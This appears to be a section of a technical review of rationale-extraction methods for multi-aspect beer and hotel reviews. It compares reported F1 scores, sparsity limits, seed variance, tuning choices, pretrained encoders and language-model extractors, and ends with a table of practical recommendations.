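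Code and tuning can change a method's score even when the data stays the same. The A2I paper takes its hotel-review scores for RNP from the FR paper, while the MRD paper reports new ones for reviews prepared in the same way. At about 10% sparsity, RNP's F1 rose from 47.1% in the copied scores to 51.4% in the new ones for location, from 33.5% to 43.1% for service and from 31.6% to 35.6% for cleanliness. A lead of less than 10 points over a copied baseline may therefore disappear when someone retrains the baseline.

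Even the formula for F1 can differ between papers. In the MRD paper, F1 is the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall. In the main beer results of Zhang and colleagues, F1 is lower than the harmonic mean in 17 of 18 cases, probably because they calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores. For example, CR's precision of 60.3% and recall of 35.4% for smell have a harmonic mean of 44.6%, but the reported F1 is 39.0%.

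This affects a later comparison with BERT encoders, in which Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 55.1% for MRD on the smell aspect and copy a figure of 49.1% for CR. Recalculating CR's F1 from its precision and recall gives 51.9%, which reduces MRD's lead from 6.0 points to 3.2, less than MRD's standard deviation of 4.5 points in that test. The two methods also seem to have used different versions of the reviews, so it is unclear whether MRD has any advantage here.

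### Comparisons within one paper

A comparison is more informative if the same researchers trained all the methods on the same data. Judging from their description, Liu and colleagues did this on the hotel reviews for Inter-RAT as well as RNP, MCD and MRD. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Hotel aspect | Sparsity | RNP | Inter-RAT | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
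| Location | 10% | 51.4 | 36.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| | 20% | 47.0 | 32.9 | 47.3 | 48.6 |
| | 30% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 34.8 | 39.5 |
| Service | 10% | 43.1 | 32.4 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| | 20% | 40.4 | 31.7 | 41.4 | 44.0 |
| | 30% | 21.1 | 28.7 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| Cleanliness | 10% | 35.6 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| | 20% | 30.1 | 31.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| | 30% | 23.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 28.9 |

RNP beats Inter-RAT in six of the nine settings, including by 15 points for location at 10%. These results are poor evidence for Inter-RAT's adjustment, but hotel reviews are not the best test of it. Liu and colleagues describe them as having less correlation between features than the beer reviews, so Inter-RAT has less correlation to remove.

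MRD's average lead over RNP is 2.3 points at 10% and 20% sparsity, but 10.6 points at 30%. Most of its advantage on hotel reviews therefore comes from 30% sparsity, where the extractor keeps about three times as many words as people marked. NIR, an extractor that adds noise to its rationales to prevent degeneration, beats MRD on cleanliness at 10% sparsity, with a score of 37.6%.

On the correlated beer reviews, FR beats Inter-RAT in eight of nine settings, with 79.6% against 68.6% for appearance at 20%. Much of this lead may come from label balancing, because FR had balanced labels and the Inter-RAT figures are again copied. RNP, retrained with balanced labels in 2024, averages 55.8% over the nine settings, above FR's 53.8%. FR's lead therefore doesn't establish that degeneration, the only problem it targets, was the larger problem.

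Retraining an older method can also put it at a disadvantage. This happened to INVRAT in the CR experiments, where Zhang and colleagues had to predict the other aspects' ratings from the text. INVRAT's F1 was 6.7 points above RNP's for appearance but only 0.7 above for smell and 1.0 for palate.

The filled-in ratings may contain the shortcut. A model that predicts palate ratings from whole reviews can use the smell text, so a review with praise for the smell and criticism of the palate may get a favourable palate rating. These are the reviews that should separate the environments. The re-run shows what INVRAT achieves without real ratings for the other aspects, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works with them.

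### How much room a score leaves

Because the length of the rationale limits F1, a small gain can mean either that a method hardly helps or that little was left to gain. The annotated appearance reviews average 126.8 words, of which people marked 22.6. An extractor that keeps 10% selects 12.7 words. If all of them are correct, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 12.7}{12.7 + 22.6} = 72\%.$$

At 30% it selects 38 words, of which at most 22.6 can be correct:

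$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 22.6}{38.0 + 22.6} = 75\%.$$

The next table gives the same limit for all six aspects, calculated from the slightly different marked shares that Liu and colleagues report. The limits apply when the extractor keeps exactly the stated share of words.

| Aspect | Words marked | Limit at 10% | Limit at 20% | Limit at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 18.5% | 70 | 96 | 76 |
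| Beer smell | 15.6% | 78 | 88 | 68 |
| Beer palate | 12.4% | 89 | 77 | 58 |
| Hotel location | 8.5% | 92 | 60 | 44 |
| Hotel service | 11.5% | 93 | 73 | 55 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 8.9% | 94 | 62 | 46 |

For appearance at 30%, NIR, MCD and MRD all score between 73.3% and 73.5%. They select nearly all the marked words, and even RNP has a recall of 94.3%, so this setting can no longer distinguish between good methods. Appearance at 20% is more useful because the highest possible score is 96% and the best of these methods scores 84.1%. For the hotel aspects, the 10% setting leaves the most room for improvement.

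Small differences in the actual sparsity matter too. In the comparison at "about 10%", RNP kept 11.3% of the words for appearance and MCD kept 9.5%, which limits their F1 scores to 76% and 68%. Judging by F1 alone would therefore understate MCD's improvement, because MCD leads by only 3.9 points in F1 but by 15 points in precision (94.2% against 79.2%).

A reader can also check the reported sparsity. If all the figures come from pooled word counts, precision times sparsity equals recall times the share of words that are marked, because both products give the share of words that are both selected and marked. INVRAT's copied appearance scores (42.6% precision and 31.5% recall) imply a sparsity of about 13%, but the table lists 10%. For palate, the implied sparsity is about 14%. Such a difference can be larger than the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

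### Results change with the encoder

Most of these comparisons use a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a small recurrent network that reads text word by word. Someone building an extractor today would more likely start from a pretrained language model. In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared three encoders on decorrelated appearance reviews, with sparsity set close to that of the human annotations. They used the small version of ELECTRA, which, like BERT, is pretrained on large amounts of text. The table shows F1 in per cent.

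| Method | GRU | ELECTRA | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| FR | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| MCD | 80.1 | 85.2 | 87.1 |

FR scores slightly higher than MCD with a GRU but 57 points lower with BERT. Random selection would score about 18.5% here, so RNP does worse than chance with either pretrained encoder. The RNP and FR scores come from the FR paper, but Liu and colleagues also trained FR with ELECTRA themselves. FR's F1 was 18.0% for appearance, 56.7% for smell and 11.3% for palate, compared with 85.2%, 82.3% and 61.6% for MCD.

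FR's accuracy in this test was still 86.5% for appearance, although its precision of 19.1% was what one would expect from random words.

Liu and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models overfit easily and that spurious correlations make this worse. Because a pretrained extractor already represents the text well, it may also more easily infer the label from the whole review and encode it in the selection. That would be consistent with the near-random selections, but the experiment doesn't test it. Liu and colleagues call the obstacles to using pretrained models "mysterious" and acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the settings. They want research papers to use small models until this is resolved.

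Unlike MCD, MRD performs worse with BERT than with a GRU. On the beer reviews at 10% sparsity, switching from a GRU to BERT lowers its F1 from 65.7% to 54.6% for appearance and from 68.1% to 55.1% for smell. The standard deviation for appearance rises from 1.1 to 8.8 points. The MCD test used different reviews and a different sparsity, so these results do not show which method works better with BERT. A developer who needs a pretrained encoder should try both rather than rely on their ranking in the GRU tables.

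### What an average over seeds can hide

RNP's F1 for smell at 10% sparsity averages 43.5% with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, which suggests that one of the five runs failed. Four runs with an F1 of 54.4% and one with zero would give an average of 43.5% and a standard deviation of 21.8 points.

On this reading, about 11 points of MCD's 22-point lead come from better rationales in the runs that worked, and the rest come from avoiding the failed run. For hotel location at 30%, RNP scores 28.2% with a standard deviation of 13.7 points, which is consistent with four runs at about 35% and one close to zero. MCD scores 34.8%, so nearly all of its advantage there would come from avoiding a failed run.

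A developer with a few annotated reviews can train RNP five times, discard the failed run and keep one that works. Without annotations, the failed run may be hard to recognise, so a reliable method is more useful.

Small leads need a comparison with the noise. For hotel location at 10%, MRD scores 54.4% and MCD 52.7%, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.4 points over five runs. The standard error of the difference is

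$$\sqrt{\frac{1.6^2 + 2.4^2}{5-1}} \approx 1.4,$$

so a lead of 1.7 points could easily be chance. At 30% the lead is 4.7 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is much harder to explain that way. Neither calculation covers the uncertainty from the test set, which has only 200 reviews for each hotel aspect.

### Tuning on accuracy or on annotations

Researchers also need a measure for choosing the learning rate, the penalties and the final epoch. Accuracy needs no annotations, but it can favour the wrong model. Tuning on accuracy made FR look worse than it was in the CR experiments. Zhang and colleagues gave FR an unsuitable learning rate because its accuracy fell at CR's lower rate. In one of their examples, the lower rate raised F1 by 8.4 points while reducing accuracy by 2.4.

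Liu and colleagues' results show the same weakness. At 10% sparsity, FR is slightly more accurate than MCD for both smell and palate, but its F1 is 13.7 points lower for smell and 10.8 points lower for palate.

They stopped training based on accuracy on the development set. For the appearance aspect, this set has 28,488 positive and 1,318 negative reviews, and they describe balancing only the training data. On the full development set, a model that is right on 80% of each class has 80% accuracy, while one that is right on 90% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones has 87%. Selecting by plain accuracy would favor the second model. Averaging the accuracy on positive and negative reviews avoids this error, but it still can't detect a shortcut.

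Comparing the selected words with human annotations tests them directly, but reporting the setting that scores best on the test annotations inflates the result. If ten equally good settings have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points above their true average, which is more than MRD's average lead over MCD. The reimplemented baselines in the 2023 paper were "manually tuned multiple times to determine the optimal settings", with no definition of "optimal".

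A fair comparison gives each method the same number of trials and the same selection rule, then reports the result on annotations not used for selection. If the method is meant for people who have no annotations, the researchers should not use any for tuning either. Otherwise those people cannot reach the published score.

### Does overlap with human marks measure causality?

High overlap shows that the selected words concern the right aspect, but not that they determine the label or that the predictor uses the informative ones among them. This is a problem for treating overlap as a measure of causality, as Liu and colleagues do. For example, a rule that selects every sentence containing "smell", "aroma" or "nose" would probably have high precision for smell on beer reviews, even though it uses no ratings or information about what makes a smell rating positive.

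The disagreement is partly about what an extractor is for. In the A2I paper, Liu and colleagues describe its purpose as explaining the connection between a text and its label in the dataset, independently of any model. Overlap with human annotations is a natural test for that purpose, provided the annotations are correct. A developer who wants to know whether a deployed smell model depends on taste needs evidence about that model, such as how its predictions change when the sentiment of the taste sentences is reversed.

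Low overlap is also ambiguous, since people may leave out valid evidence. In the hotel reviews, an extractor gets no credit for selecting a good sentence that the students left unmarked. This may explain some of the low scores for cleanliness, where no method in the MRD paper exceeds 37.6% at 10% sparsity, although the highest possible score is 94%.

At 30% sparsity, MRD finds 88.0% of the marked words for location but only 62.1% for cleanliness, although it selects more than three times as many words as people marked. Unmarked evidence elsewhere in the review can't explain the low recall for cleanliness, because MRD selects enough words to include the marked ones too. It may be selecting text about the room or the service instead, but only measuring the share of selected words that concern other aspects would show this.

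Overlap scores can also be low for the short rationales that CR is designed to produce. If annotators marked the ten-word sentence "The smell is lovely, with lemon and a little grass", the rationale "lovely" would have perfect precision but only 10% recall. Its F1 would be 18%, even if that word were enough to determine the rating. Precision is therefore the better measure for short rationales, together with a test of how the prediction changes when the selected words are removed.

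### Language models as extractors

A prompt to a language model can name the aspect, for example by requesting the words that justify the smell rating. RNP receives the rating as a number without the aspect's name, so it has to infer which part of the review the number refers to. A language model that can interpret the word "smell" should be less likely to select the taste sentence just because it predicts the smell rating.

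The prompted Llama model in the A2I experiments produced poor rationales, and it came close to the scores of FR with A2I only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version is therefore the stronger baseline for judging Liu and colleagues' claim that their results are comparable to or better than those of a representative language model.

This is weak evidence about prompting in general, since much stronger models have appeared. A current model would probably find the smell sentence in most beer reviews, but only a score on the annotated reviews could confirm that. A language model determines its own rationale length, so the comparison should use the same sparsity for both systems, and a program should check that every selected phrase occurs in the review. The beer reviews have also been public since 2012, so the model may have been trained on them.

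Even if a prompted language model selects the right words, they don't explain a prediction the way RNP's selection does. If the model reads the whole review, gives a smell rating and then quotes the sentence about smell, the rating may still depend on the taste. To guarantee that the rating is computed only from the selected words, the developer can have the language model select them and train a separate predictor that receives nothing else. The selection then doesn't depend on how well taste predicts the smell rating in the training data. The language model could still choose words to suit a rating it has already inferred, so the prompt should ask for all the text about the smell, favourable or not.

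In the appendix of the MRD paper, Liu and colleagues propose the opposite arrangement, in which a small extractor prepares data for a large language model. They argue that small models trained on one dataset are easier to control, and that fine-tuning the large model on extracted rationales might keep harmful information out of it. Training on these shorter texts would also need less memory. The paper does not test the idea.

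Using extracted rationales to clean a fine-tuning dataset of multi-aspect reviews depends on first stopping the extractor from exploiting spurious correlations between aspects. If the extractor selects taste text for the smell label, the cleaned dataset pairs taste sentences with smell ratings and leaves out the smell sentences. A language model fine-tuned on this dataset would be less likely to learn how smell descriptions relate to smell ratings than one trained on the full reviews.

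### Choosing by what is available

A developer should start with RNP, trained on balanced labels with several seeds. It takes little compute, and its results in the re-runs can be much better than those in older tables. If its off-aspect share is already low, a more complicated method may add little.

If RNP fails and only the target rating is available, MCD is the easiest method to try next. It needs no environments or extra labels and can predict from the rationale alone. Liu and colleagues trained it on a single graphics card and found that it reached about the same F1 as FR with less training. MRD often has slightly better rationales but needs another predictor afterwards. CR needs more computation, and Zhang and colleagues used four graphics cards. Inter-RAT's hotel results make it harder to recommend as a first choice.

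A developer with several hundred annotated reviews can train the extractor directly on the marked words instead of having to infer the aspect from the rating. A smaller set is better kept for choosing between models and for the final test.

The options in the table can be combined. A2I, for example, can be added to any extractor that has a predictor to attack.

| What the developer has | What to try | What to check |
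|---|---|---|
| Only the target rating | RNP with balanced labels, then MCD or MRD | Off-aspect share; for MRD, a rationale no longer than the target text |
| Ratings for the other aspects and many reviews | Training on a decorrelated subset | Rationales on ordinary reviews, which the filter removed |
| Ratings for all aspects but too few reviews to filter | MARE | Whether the smell prediction changes when only the taste text does |
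| Only an overall rating | ConRAT | Whether one of its concepts matches each aspect |
| Groups of reviews in which the shortcut differs in strength | INVRAT | Label balance across groups, and selection of the overall verdict |
| A few dozen to a few hundred annotated reviews | Choosing between seeds and settings | Final score on annotations not used for the choice |
| More annotated reviews | Training the extractor on the marked words | Reviews from other sources than the annotated ones |
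| A text generator that can edit one aspect at a time | Counterfactuals with the target aspect and its label reversed | A sample of rewrites, to confirm that the other aspects are unchanged |
| Computing time for many training runs | Repeated counterfactual augmentation | Precision after each round, since errors can grow |
| A capable language model | Prompted selection with a separate predictor | Exact quotation, and F1 at the same sparsity as the alternatives |
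| Rationales full of punctuation or stock words | A2I added to the current extractor | Whether the attacker's success rate falls to about 50% |
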